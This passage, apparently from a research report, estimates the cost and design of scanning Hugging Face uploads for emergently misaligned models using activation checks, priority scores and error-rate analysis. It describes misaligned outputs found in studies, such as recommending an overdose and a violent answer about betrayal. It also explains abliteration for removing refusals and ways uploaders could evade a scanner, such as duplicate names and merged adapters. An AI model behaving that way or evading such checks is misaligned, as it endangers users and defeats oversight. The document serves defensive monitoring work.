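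Adapters are even cheaper to scan. Those in the trait-space study have rank 16 and change two matrices per layer, so an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B is about 14 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a full fine-tune. If the hub groups adapters by base model in its queue, the base stays loaded and each adapter might take two seconds. A million of them would then cost about $1,500. The savings are smaller for an adapter whose base is rarely used, because the scanner has to load the whole base for a single check.

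A weight-delta check on a full fine-tune needs no GPU, but it still has to read the upload's 16 gigabytes unless it looks at only a few matrices. Assuming an ordinary server costs $0.40 an hour, a minute costs 0.7 cents. The hub would save about $12,000 across 310,000 uploads, which is little reason to prefer the less accurate check. A careless design could eliminate that saving. Fully decomposing every matrix of an 8-billion-weight model takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than three times as many as the forward passes, and runs on a slower processor.

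### A million models at late-2026 prices

Scanning one million models at 60 seconds each would take about 16,700 GPU-hours, which a hundred GPUs could finish in a week. The price depends on which GPU the hub rents and how one measures the rent.

In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per hour, and the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives list prices from the marketplace of Massed Compute, a GPU rental company, including some for older and smaller cards. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a late-November price for Nvidia's newer B200.

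| GPU and type of price | Per hour | One million models |
|---|---|---|
| L40S, list price | $0.97 | $16,000 |
| A100, list price | $1.35 | $23,000 |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $46,000 |
| H100, median advertised rate | $3.53 | $59,000 |
| B200, implied rental price | $9.52 | $159,000 |

The table uses 60 seconds for every card, which is roughly right because most of that time is spent loading. A B200 would sit idle for nearly all of it. The cheap L40S is the better choice for this job. It is perhaps a third as fast as an H100, but it would still finish the forward passes in under a second, and its 48 gigabytes of memory easily hold a 16-gigabyte model.

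The index of completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October, and H100 prices rose again in the last week of November. Even if prices doubled, a million checks would cost under $100,000. At October's price, checking all 3,273,389 public repositories would cost about $150,000 if each contained a language model of this size, but only about a tenth of them could be checked at all.

### Moving 2.56 petabytes

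For the Malspark scan, Faisal reports 2.56 petabytes of weights in 226,310 GGUF repositories, an average of 11.3 gigabytes each. One machine reading 1 gigabyte per second would take about 30 days to read them all, and a hundred such machines would take about seven hours.

Reading this data inside the hub's own data centre costs little beyond the machines' time. Scanning from outside would cost more, because cloud companies charge for data that leaves their network. At an assumed $0.05 to $0.09 per gigabyte, transferring the GGUF repositories once would cost between $128,000 and $230,000. The GPU time for the same repositories, at 60 seconds each, would cost about $10,000.

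The sender normally pays this fee, so Hugging Face would pay it unless it passed the charge on. The outside firm could avoid most of the fee by renting machines in the same data centre as the files. It could also read less data, because GGUF repositories often contain the same model compressed to several sizes, and a scanner needs only one of them.

A misalignment check has to read a model's weights. This expense is smaller for existing code scanners because they can often read only the instructions in a pickle-based model file, which take up a tiny part of it.

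### Models too large for one GPU

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The obvious way to run a fine-tune of it is to rent eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Mills lists the H200 at $3.62 an hour. Reading the file at 1 gigabyte per second takes 11 minutes, while all eight GPUs are rented but idle, so the check costs at least $5.40, more than a hundred times the cost for the 8-billion-weight model.

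However, a forward-pass check doesn't need the whole model in memory. The scanner can load the first layer, pass all 115 prompts through it, keep the activations and overwrite that layer with the next one. A single H100 could process the file this way in the same 11 minutes for about 50 cents, and would still spend most of that time reading the file.

This trick would be too slow for a behavioural evaluation. An answer of 600 tokens takes about 600 forward passes, and rereading 671 gigabytes for each pass would take more than four days. For very large models, a check that generates no text therefore costs less to run.

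It is unclear whether the check would work on the largest models, since Nghiem's team tested nothing larger than 14 billion weights. Calibration would also be much harder, because full fine-tuning usually takes several GPUs for an 8-billion-weight model and a large cluster for DeepSeek-V3. A sensible hub would leave these models out of the automatic queue and have somebody examine them individually, since there are few of them and the labs that publish the originals have usually tested those already.

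### New uploads and new versions

After clearing the backlog, the hub has to keep up with new uploads. Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, and Düzgün counted 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026, 604 days later. The increase works out to about 3,100 repositories a day. That rate is probably too high, because Protect AI counted only the repositories it had scanned, whereas Laufer and colleagues found 1.86 million models in a 2025 snapshot of the whole site.

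The rate is lower when measured from the count that Wu's team made on 28 February 2026. The Hub gained 603,880 repositories in the 271 days between that count and the Malspark scan, or about 2,200 a day. Both figures are net of deletions, so the number of uploads is somewhat higher.

If a tenth of these can be checked, the scanner gets around 220 new models a day. Hugging Face's summer report gives a figure of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. If Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, as Lambert and Brand found, the total is between 260 and 300. The two estimates agree fairly well, and 300 a day is a cautious figure for planning.

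Owners also change their files. Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.2 versions per repository. Applying that ratio to 300 new models a day gives 960 checks a day, or about 350,000 a year. At 60 seconds each, the checks would take 16 GPU-hours a day, so a single H100 could keep up with the Hub's new language models. Renting it for those hours would cost about $16,000 a year. The actual cost would be lower, because many new versions probably don't change the weights.

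Changing the check could require scanning the models again. If the hub replaces its directions because they miss a kind of misalignment, it doesn't have to rerun all 310,000 models as long as it has stored each one's average activation vector. It only has to multiply the stored vectors by the new directions. Each vector of 4,096 numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so all 310,000 would take about 5 gigabytes. Changing the prompts or the layer would still require new forward passes. The hub could prepare for a change of layer by storing the averages for every layer, which would take about 160 gigabytes, but it would then lose the saving from stopping halfway through the file.

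### The price of asking the model questions

The alternative to reading activations is a behavioural evaluation, in which the model writes answers and another model grades them. In the trait-space study, each of the 72 answers could be up to 600 tokens long, and grading them took 144 calls to GPT-4o, because it graded each answer once for alignment and once for whether it made sense.

If each call to the judge contains 800 tokens of instructions, question and answer, grading costs 29 cents at $2.50 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o in 2025. Writing the answers adds little, because the GPU can work on all 72 at once. If that takes 15 seconds on top of the 60 for loading, GPU time costs 6 cents. The whole evaluation costs about 35 cents, seven or eight times as much as the forward-pass check.

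A cheaper judge would narrow the gap. Nghiem and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the answers of their 36 finished test models, and it classified every model as dangerous or safe exactly as GPT-4o had. The judges disagreed about some individual answers, but the hub mostly needs a verdict on the whole model. At Gemini's 2025 price of about $0.30 per million tokens, grading costs 3 or 4 cents and the evaluation about 9 cents, which is only twice the price of reading activations for a full fine-tune.

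Seventy-two answers are not many, though. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6%, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 72) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

Such a model could easily score 3% or 9%. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes about 560 answers, which raises the cost to around $2.30 per upload with GPT-4o as the judge. Evaluating 310,000 uploads this way would cost more than $700,000. The hub would do better to save long evaluations for uploads that a cheaper test has flagged.

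### Calibrating one base model

The forward-pass check needs calibration, unlike a behavioural evaluation. The twelve calibration runs per base model in the trait-space study produced 156 checkpoints, and the team had to score the behaviour of each one. Deriving the seven directions takes another 2,100 short forward passes, which use almost no compute.

Each run made two passes over 1,000 training examples. At a generous half hour of H100 time per run, training would cost $16. Scoring would cost $47, nearly all of it for the judge. Repeating the published procedure on a new base model would cost about $65 in GPU rental and grading fees.

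A hub would need more than that, given how badly the check did on full fine-tunes and long harmless runs. A fuller set might look like this:

| Part of the calibration | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The published procedure | 12 adapter runs, 156 scored checkpoints | $65 |
| Full fine-tunes | 12 runs at 4 GPU-hours, scored the same way | $185 |
| Two more adapter ranks | 24 adapter runs, scored the same way | $130 |
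| Harmful data in other formats | 12 adapter runs, scored the same way | $65 |
| Long harmless runs | 12 runs, each five times as long | $80 |
| Failed runs and adjustments | one third extra | $175 |
| Total | | $700 |

The extra ranks may be unnecessary. When Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 on the same data, the activations shifted in nearly the same direction. The cosine was 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16, and 0.94 between 16 and 128. But the average misalignment rate rose from 7% to 29%, so the hub should at least test whether its threshold still works.

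The allowance for failed runs comes from the same study. The team had to choose the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) separately for each model and dataset. The usual rate damaged Llama's answers on insecure code, so they halved it. When they fully fine-tuned Mistral on number sequences, it stopped producing coherent answers at both rates they tried. Two working days per base model seems a reasonable guess for the time needed to notice and fix such failures. At ordinary engineering salaries, those two days cost more than all the computing.

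Storage can become expensive if the hub keeps every checkpoint. The 156 checkpoints from twelve full fine-tunes of an 8-billion-weight model take up 2.5 terabytes. At that size, the checkpoints for 200 base models would take up 500 terabytes and cost about $10,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $0.02 per gigabyte. The hub should keep the activation averages and test results and delete most of the weights.

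### How many base models to calibrate

No one has published the share of derivatives that come from the most popular base models, but a single family can be large. In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues analysed, IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, though only 18 came directly from the original. Since the scanner traces every upload back to a calibrated ancestor, one calibration could cover all the language models in such a family.

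For a rough estimate, suppose that the Hub has 1,500 base models that matter, about the number of leading models that Lambert and Brand tracked. In many popularity rankings, the item in place k is about 1/k times as popular as the item in first place. If the number of derivatives per base model followed this pattern, the top 30 base models would account for half of all derivatives and the top 200 for three quarters.

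But the rule would also give the top model about 39,000 of the 310,000 derivatives. That looks like too many, because the 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer report are spread across a large and varied family of models. If popularity falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√k, the top model has about 4,100. The hub would then need around 390 calibrations to cover half of the derivatives, and 200 would cover only 35%. The real distribution is probably somewhere between the two, and Hugging Face could measure it in an afternoon by counting its own tags.

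Calibration only pays for itself on popular base models. The forward-pass check costs about 30 cents less per upload than the 35-cent evaluation, so recovering the $700 spent on calibration takes about 2,300 checks. Counting the backlog and a year's new versions, the average derivative needs about two checks in the first year, so a base model needs around 1,100 derivatives to recover the cost in that time. Between 14 and 36 base models have that many, depending on which of the two rules is more accurate. With the cheaper judge, the saving shrinks to about 5 cents, and at most five base models would have enough derivatives.

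A developer who tests every checkpoint of one base model over many training runs does save money. But a hub hosts derivatives of hundreds of base models, many of which have few derivatives. For those, it would be cheaper to ask each upload 72 questions. Doing this for all of the first year's roughly 660,000 checks would cost about $230,000 with GPT-4o as the judge, or $60,000 with Gemini. The forward-pass check would cost $30,000 in GPU time plus $140,000 to calibrate 200 base models.

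### Low, middle and high cases

The low case assumes that many uploads are adapters, files load quickly, and one person can run the whole system. The high case assumes that a third of the Hub can be checked, files load slowly, and an outside company does the scanning and pays for the data transfer.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads in the backlog | 200,000 | 310,000 | 1,000,000 |
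| Checks of new uploads and versions in a year | 234,000 | 350,000 | 1,168,000 |
| GPU time per check | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 seconds |
| GPU price per hour | $0.97 | $2.74 | $3.53 |
| Base models calibrated | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Calibration cost per base model | $70 | $700 | $2,000 |
| Staff, at $250,000 a year each | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| **Backlog, GPU time** | $500 | $14,000 | $177,000 |
| **New checks, GPU time** | $600 | $16,000 | $206,000 |
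| **Calibration** | $3,500 | $140,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Data transfer** | $0 | $0 | $1,225,000 |
| **Staff** | $250,000 | $750,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **First year** | **$255,000** | **$920,000** | **$4,600,000** |

The transfer fee in the high case assumes 11.3 gigabytes per check at $0.05 per gigabyte. The table includes the cost of checking every upload in the backlog, although some would have to wait until the hub had calibrated their base models. It leaves out the cost of checking very large models and of running longer evaluations on flagged uploads.

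GPU time for the checks makes up 3% of the middle total. If models took ten times as long to load, the total would rise by about 30%, while doubling the staff would raise it by 80%. The staffing figures are guesses, and they are the most likely to be too low, because people will complain when the scanner publicly flags their models, and somebody has to answer them.

### Who could pay

Hugging Face could run the scan most cheaply because it already stores the files. Security companies have been willing to scan the Hub in return for having their results displayed there. By April 2025, Protect AI had answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, each in about 8 milliseconds. Responses that fast must be stored results, so showing a misalignment result to millions of visitors should add very little to the cost. The GPUs and calibrations would be new expenses for a vendor, which it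 could probably recover only by selling the same check to companies for their private models.

Nvidia may soon be the one to decide whether to add these checks. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, more than ten thousand times the middle estimate of the scanning cost. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) lists safety and model evaluation among the things that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineering could help improve, but he makes no specific commitment and does not mention misalignment. He also says that more than 200,000 companies use the platform. If they shared the cost, each would pay less than $5 a year.

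Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face and expects to close it in the first half of 2027, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says, citing Reuters, that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

If the Hub added a misalignment check, Nvidia, as its owner, would be putting warnings on competitors' models while having more than 500 of its own models there. Huang promises that the platform will keep supporting models from every developer. Publishing the check's prompts, thresholds and calibration results would let other developers verify that Nvidia treats their models like its own, but it would also help anyone trying to get a misaligned model past the scanner.

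## Which uploads to scan first

Each check costs about five cents, so a hub doesn't need to ration GPU time very strictly. It still has to decide which base models to calibrate first, which of the 310,000 uploads in the backlog to start with, and which flagged models somebody should examine by hand. Download counts are a good guide to the backlog, but they work poorly for new uploads, which all start at zero, and for models that matter mostly because other people have built on them.

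### A few models get nearly all the downloads

By the end of July 2026, 1.5% of the Hub's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of its downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report. That is about 44,000 repositories out of 2.96 million.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the 30 days to 9 July 2026, which had 2.81 billion downloads in total. The top 100 models had 53.4% of these and the top 1,000 had 89.2%. Nobody seems to have published a total for the top 10,000, but the model in 3,000th place had 71,206 downloads, so the next 7,000 can't have had more than 498 million together. The top 1,000 therefore had between 76% and 89% of the top 10,000's downloads.

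Most of these popular models would never go through a misalignment check. Text-generation models accounted for only 17.6% of downloads in Friedman's sample, and just one of the top ten, Qwen3-0.6B, was labelled as one. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into vectors for search engines and cannot write an answer. A hub should therefore rank only the uploads it can check.

Derivatives get a substantial share of downloads. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled 2,875 popular models. Of these models' downloads, 21% went to supervised fine-tunes (models trained further on examples of the desired output), 16% to models with continued pretraining (more training on large amounts of general data), and 4% to compressed models. The paper also attributes 7% of downloads to models with two or more rounds of changes, but the shares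 it lists for different kinds of second-round change add up to 16%. The 7% may cover only models with more than two rounds.

A hub cannot use the 21% figure to work out how many downloads go to the fine-tunes it would check. The labelled models include image and speech models, and a chat model that a lab made from its own raw model counts as a derivative. The sample also covers only 49.6% of all downloads, and small community fine-tunes are more likely to fall outside it.

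The spring report by Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models, which looks like a misreading. Longpre's team took the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks, and because the list kept changing, they ended up with 2,875 different models.

### How the Hub counts a download

One model can consist of dozens of files, so the Hub counts requests for only a few of them, called query files. Each request adds one to the model's download count. The default query file is `config.json`, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, but some libraries have their own, such as `adapter_config.json` for adapters.

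The Hub's download count also includes HEAD requests, which ask only for a file's details and don't fetch the file. Libraries send them to check whether a saved copy is current, so a user who loads the same model every morning can add a download a day. In GGUF repositories, every GGUF file counts, so someone who copies a repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads.

Automated jobs inflate download counts much further. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automatic tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone was using. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report by the news site The AI Wire, says that programs and people downloaded the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in seven months, while it had 5,156 likes.

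Other errors make a model look less popular than it is. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers from its own copy, as Lambert and Brand point out. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. Some models' download counts stay at zero because their library doesn't use the files that the Hub counts. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, mentions that this happened in April 2026 to models for mflux, an image-generation program for Apple computers.

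The Hub publishes two download totals, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The all-time total should never fall, but the forum thread shows it falling for three popular models in June 2026. Qwen3.5-4B's total fell by 1.7 million, or 8.6%, in five days. A Hugging Face staff member replied that this was a known issue.

Hugging Face may have made larger revisions to its download counts. Longpre's team found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025. 华尔街见闻 reports that a year later 85.6% of models had fewer than 200, which leaves only about 426,000 with at least 200, although the Hub had grown by about a million models. Longpre's team counted only one download per user per day, so their number should have been the lower one. A change in how Hugging Face counts downloads would explain the difference better than deletions would.

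A hub that uses downloads to set priorities should count distinct users, as Longpre's team did, and leave out known test programs. It should also store the highest total each model has reached, so that a correction doesn't push a model back below a threshold. Only Hugging Face can do all of this. An outside company sees the public totals and has to save them every day to build a history. A publisher can get daily figures, but only for its own models.

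### Other signs that people use a model

Some models reach many users without many downloads. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by different companies, publishes how much text the most popular models process. Lambert and Brand found that MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025, received 27.2% of OpenRouter's traffic to leading open models by January, without a matching rise in Hugging Face downloads. Longpre's team distrusts OpenRouter's figures because OpenRouter's users favour models they can't get through another service. For a hub, the bigger drawback is that a hobbyist's fine-tune will almost never appear in such a ranking. Knowing whether any company hosts the fine-tune is more useful, because people who use it through that company may never see the Hub's warnings.

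Spaces are small web applications that run on the Hub, and there are about 1.5 million of them, according to 凤凰网. A model's page lists the Spaces that use it. One busy Space can expose thousands of people to a model it has downloaded only once, so the number of visitors matters more than the number of Spaces, but outsiders can't see how many visitors a Space has.

Compressed copies are a better public signal. They show that somebody expects people to run the model on their own machines, and people often download the copy instead of the original. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire. In Longpre's data, three groups that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The hub should add the downloads of all copies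 to those of the original, since misaligned weights usually stay misaligned when compressed. The number of copies is a weaker signal than their downloads, because some accounts convert almost every model they find.

Descendants matter for the same reason. IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 derivatives, 18 of them direct children. Laufer and colleagues report that only two of these children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the other 128 derivatives descend from those two models. If either had been misaligned, the problem could have spread to dozens of other models, even if few people had downloaded the misaligned model itself.

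Likes and trending scores respond quickly, but they measure attention. Only one model is in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads. Qwen3.8-27B received a record of more than 13,000 likes in its first month, and the hub can treat a count like that as a sign that fine-tunes of a new base model are coming. The trending score comes from Hugging Face's own formula for ranking models on its site. The repository that imitated an OpenAI release reached the trending list while it was spreading malware, so a high score is a reason to check a model soon and should not count as evidence that the model is safe.

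| Signal | What anyone can see | What only the Hub can see |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Totals for 30 days and for all time | Separate users, and requests for each file |
| Hosted inference | Which companies offer the model, and traffic rankings for the most popular | Requests through Hugging Face's own service |
| Spaces | Which public Spaces use the model | Visitors, and private Spaces |
| Compressed copies | Tagged copies and their downloads | Private copies |
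| Descendants | Tagged derivatives and their downloads | Private derivatives |
| Likes and trending score | Current values | Account activity that may reveal fake likes |

Checking these signals once a month would be too slow. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

### Names and tags

Besides an upload's exposure, Hugging Face has to estimate how likely it is to be misaligned. Models openly labeled as lacking safeguards are an obvious place to start, though not necessarily the best one. The Hub had more than 6,500 of them in July 2026, with tags including "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic", which refers to Heretic, a program that removes a model's safety training.

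In 2024, the AI researcher Andy Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals determines whether it refuses a request. Abliteration removes that part, which makes the model much more willing to answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that this "turns a model into an answering machine".

An abliterated model may explain how to build a weapon when asked, while an emergently misaligned model may recommend an overdose to somebody who says they are bored. The original study of emergent misalignment compared these behaviours in a model trained to comply with harmful requests and a model trained on insecure code. The first complied with harmful requests far more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

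Putting the 6,500 models first would therefore fill the queue with uploads whose publishers have already said what is unusual about them. Whether to host them is mainly a question for the Hub's content policy, which prohibits models designed for breaking into systems. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but other "unrestricted" models from the same account stayed up. A scanner should still check a sample of these models, because a check that measures a loss of harmlessness might flag missing refusals as misalignment. Nobody seems to have tested for this error on the Hub's abliterated models.

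The training data would be a better clue than the name. Publishers can list a model's datasets in its tags, so if a public dataset has caused misalignment in experiments, the hub can give priority to every model that lists it. Many models won't list any datasets. Longpre and colleagues found that only about 39% of downloads in 2025 went to models whose training data was both named and available. Laufer's team found wording such as "automatically generated" in the descriptions of about 30% of derivatives, which suggests that their publishers wrote little themselves.

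A reassuring name or description should never lower a model's priority, because an attacker can call a model whatever they like.

### A priority score

A simple score combines these considerations:

priority = chance of misalignment × exposure × severity ÷ cost of the scan

Exposure is the number of downloads the hub expects over the next 30 days, including downloads of copies and descendants. Severity is a rough rating of the harm bad answers could do, with 1 for an ordinary chat model and 3 for a model that gives medical advice.

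In this invented example, the hub has three uploads to scan. The first is a full fine-tune for recipes with 20,000 downloads a month. The second is a medical adapter uploaded a minute ago. The third is a full fine-tune with 40 downloads a month, but its descendants have 30,000. The hub assumes that half of those 30,000 downloads go to models that would inherit any misalignment, so the third upload's exposure is 40 + 15,000 = 15,040 downloads a month.

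| | Recipe model | Medical adapter | Little-used parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the last 30 days | 20,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Chance of misalignment | 0.05% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected exposure | 20,000 | 20 | 15,040 |
| Severity | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of the scan | $0.046 | $0.0015 | $0.046 |
| **Priority** | **217** | **400** | **654** |

The parent ranks first and the recipe model last, whereas a ranking by popularity would put the recipe model first and the adapter last. If exposure included only the upload's own past downloads, the parent would score less than 2 and the adapter 0. The adapter ranks above the recipe model because scanning it takes about a thirtieth of the resources, even though its expected harm (chance × exposure × severity) is only 0.6, compared with 10 for the recipe model.

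The order depends on the chances of misalignment, which are guesses in this example. If the recipe model's chance were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, it would score 870 and be scanned first. The hub could also multiply each score by the share of misaligned models that its check catches, a share that is lower for full fine-tunes than for adapters. With the miss rates from the trait-space study, this would not change the order here.

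Checking all three uploads costs less than ten cents, so the score hardly matters for a single GPU queue. It is more useful for expensive steps such as calibrating a base model, which costs $700. To choose which base model to calibrate next, the hub can add up the expected harm of all the derivatives waiting for each calibration and divide the total by that cost. It should also count derivatives that are likely to arrive soon. The ten largest families that Laufer's team studied grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, so the best time to calibrate a promising new base model is before the fast growth starts. The hub can also use the score to choose which flagged models a person should look at first, replacing the cost of the scan with the cost of that person's time.

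### New uploads start at zero

A hub that scanned models strictly in order of popularity would have reached the malicious GGUF files from November 2026 far too late. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, an average of 486 each, while the 3,000th model in Friedman's list had 71,206 downloads in a month. A rule that triggered a scan at 1,000 downloads could have caught at most two of the five by the time those downloads were counted.

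These models carried malware and fake instructions, not misaligned weights, and some of their downloads may have come from security scanners. But a misaligned upload would start in the same position, and people who tried it in its first days would have no warning.

Prioritizing by popularity works much better for the backlog. If 3.3% of the 310,000 derivatives have more than 100 downloads, as estimated earlier, checking those 10,000 would cost about $460 and cover nearly all of the group's downloads. It makes sense to check them first and the other 300,000 afterwards.

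### Thresholds, adapters and random samples

One way to handle new uploads is to scan each model when it reaches, say, 100 downloads. This works well for a model that becomes popular. If it ends up with 200,000 downloads, like the fake OpenAI release, only 0.05% of them come before the scan. The method works less well for a model that stops at 486 downloads, because about a fifth of them come before the scan.

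The hub should decide when to scan a model by counting requests for its weights in the hub's own logs. The public download count may miss scripts that fetch the weight file directly without requesting `config.json`. The hub should also combine the counts of repositories with identical weights. Otherwise an attacker could publish the same model under 50 names and keep each copy below the threshold that triggers a scan.

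Scanning every adapter on arrival avoids the wait. Suppose half of the 300 checkable models that arrive each day are adapters, with 3.2 versions each. At two seconds per version, scanning them would take 16 minutes of GPU time a day and cost about 73 cents. The forward-pass check has also worked best on adapters. However, adapters make up a small share of downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, models made with LoRA and similar methods, including image models, had 8.8% of downloads in 2025. Uploaders could also avoid the scan by merging an adapter into its base model first.

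The hub doesn't need to make this distinction if it can pay for the middle case in the cost estimate, which covers all new versions, including full fine-tunes, for about $16,000 of GPU time a year. It can then scan every upload with a calibrated base model on arrival, and the download threshold becomes more useful for deciding when a model needs a longer behavioural evaluation, which costs around $2.30. A model with an uncalibrated or unknown base, which the cheap check can't handle, could go straight to a behavioural evaluation once it has 100 downloads.

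The Hub can estimate how common misalignment is among its models by also scanning a random sample. The priority score depends on this number, which none of these rules would provide and nobody seems to have measured. If the Hub scans only popular or suspicious models, it learns little about the rest and can't properly test its guesses about which models are suspicious.

Suppose the hub picks 3,000 of the 310,000 uploads at random and gives each one the long evaluation, at a total cost of about $6,900. The forward-pass check would be unsuitable here because, with a 2% false alarm rate, it would flag about 60 harmless models, possibly many more than the number of misaligned ones. If the evaluation finds six misaligned models, the estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%, or roughly 230 to 1,350 models across all 310,000 uploads. If it finds none, the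 true rate is probably below 0.1%, because at that rate a random sample of 3,000 would contain no misaligned models only 5% of the time.

The sample protects few users directly, since it covers 1% of the uploads. It would also contain only about 100 models with more than 100 downloads. To find out how often people download a misaligned model, the hub needs a second sample in which a model's chance of selection is proportional to its downloads. The misalignment rate among downloads could be very different from the rate among uploads. If popular models were misaligned much less often than obscure ones, the hub could lower the estimated chance of misalignment for popular models in the priority score and use more of its evaluations on new and little-known uploads.

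## False alarms, missed models and what a scan result can say

Like the pickle scanners, a misalignment check will raise many false alarms because nearly all uploads are harmless. The usefulness of a flag depends on how often the check flags harmless models, how often it misses misaligned ones, and how many misaligned models are on the Hub. Researchers have measured the first two in the laboratory, but nobody knows the third.

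### One million models at laboratory error rates

Suppose a hub scans one million models and 0.1% of them are misaligned. Suppose also that its check does as well as the trait-space check did on adapters, missing 1.8% of misaligned models and flagging 2.0% of harmless ones. Of the 1,000 misaligned models, it catches

1,000 × 0.982 = 982

and of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags

999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

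That makes 20,962 flagged models, of which only 4.7% are misaligned. For every flag that is right, about 20 are wrong.

The check looked far better in the laboratory, where 213 of its 218 flags (98%) were right. Its error rates are the same in both cases. The results differ because 217 of the 468 test checkpoints (46%) were misaligned, compared with only 0.1% of the models on this imaginary hub.

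| Share misaligned | False positive rate | Misaligned models flagged | Misaligned models missed | Harmless models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 982 | 18 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9,820 | 180 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 982 | 18 | 999 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,820 | 180 | 990 | 91% |

With a check this sensitive, most flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate is about as low as the share of misaligned models. Still, a flag that is right 4.7% of the time raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21, which justifies a closer look but not a public accusation.

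The figure of 18 missed models is probably too low. The trait-space check missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints among full fine-tunes. If half of the 1,000 misaligned models were full fine-tunes and the hub used the adapter calibration for all of them, it would miss about 118.

### What a test without errors can prove

The 2.0% false positive rate is uncertain. Nghiem and colleagues counted errors per checkpoint, and all five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. The check raised none on the twelve runs that stayed harmless, which are most like a harmless upload. But twelve runs are too few to rule out a much higher rate. If the true rate were 22%, twelve independent harmless models would still all pass about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

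The same reasoning gives the limit of about 6% for the weight check for backdoors, with which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of that result is

(1 − f)⁵⁰

This equals 5% when f is 5.8%. On a million harmless models, a rate that high would mean 58,000 false alarms.

As a rule of thumb, if a check raises no false alarms on n harmless models, its false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hub would need to test about 3,000 harmless models without a false alarm. The random sample of 3,000 uploads for estimating how common misalignment is would also help here. The hub would already be giving each upload a long behavioural evaluation, so it could run the quick check on the same uploads and count the quick check's mistakes.

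### How common emergent misalignment might be

No published study seems to have measured what share of community uploads are emergently misaligned. Laboratory studies have instead measured how easily a model becomes misaligned when somebody deliberately trains it on bad data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They had the models complete 240 sentences, including one about how the speaker would respond to betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

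A model counted as consistently affected if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one in both of two training runs. Only two of the twelve models qualified, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights. Another three were affected in one run. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

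The title's reassurance applies mainly to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned by the same measure, and stopping early never avoided this at 90% of task performance. This may be partly because the test sentences also concern safety and harm, which overlap with the subject of the training data. Early stopping also requires someone to look for the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points by comparing each model with its secure twin, and a hobbyist who doesn't know the data is harmful has no reason to train one.

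Domingues and colleagues measured the eight behaviours in their benchmark, EMERGE, on questions outside the subject of the training data, using the score

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

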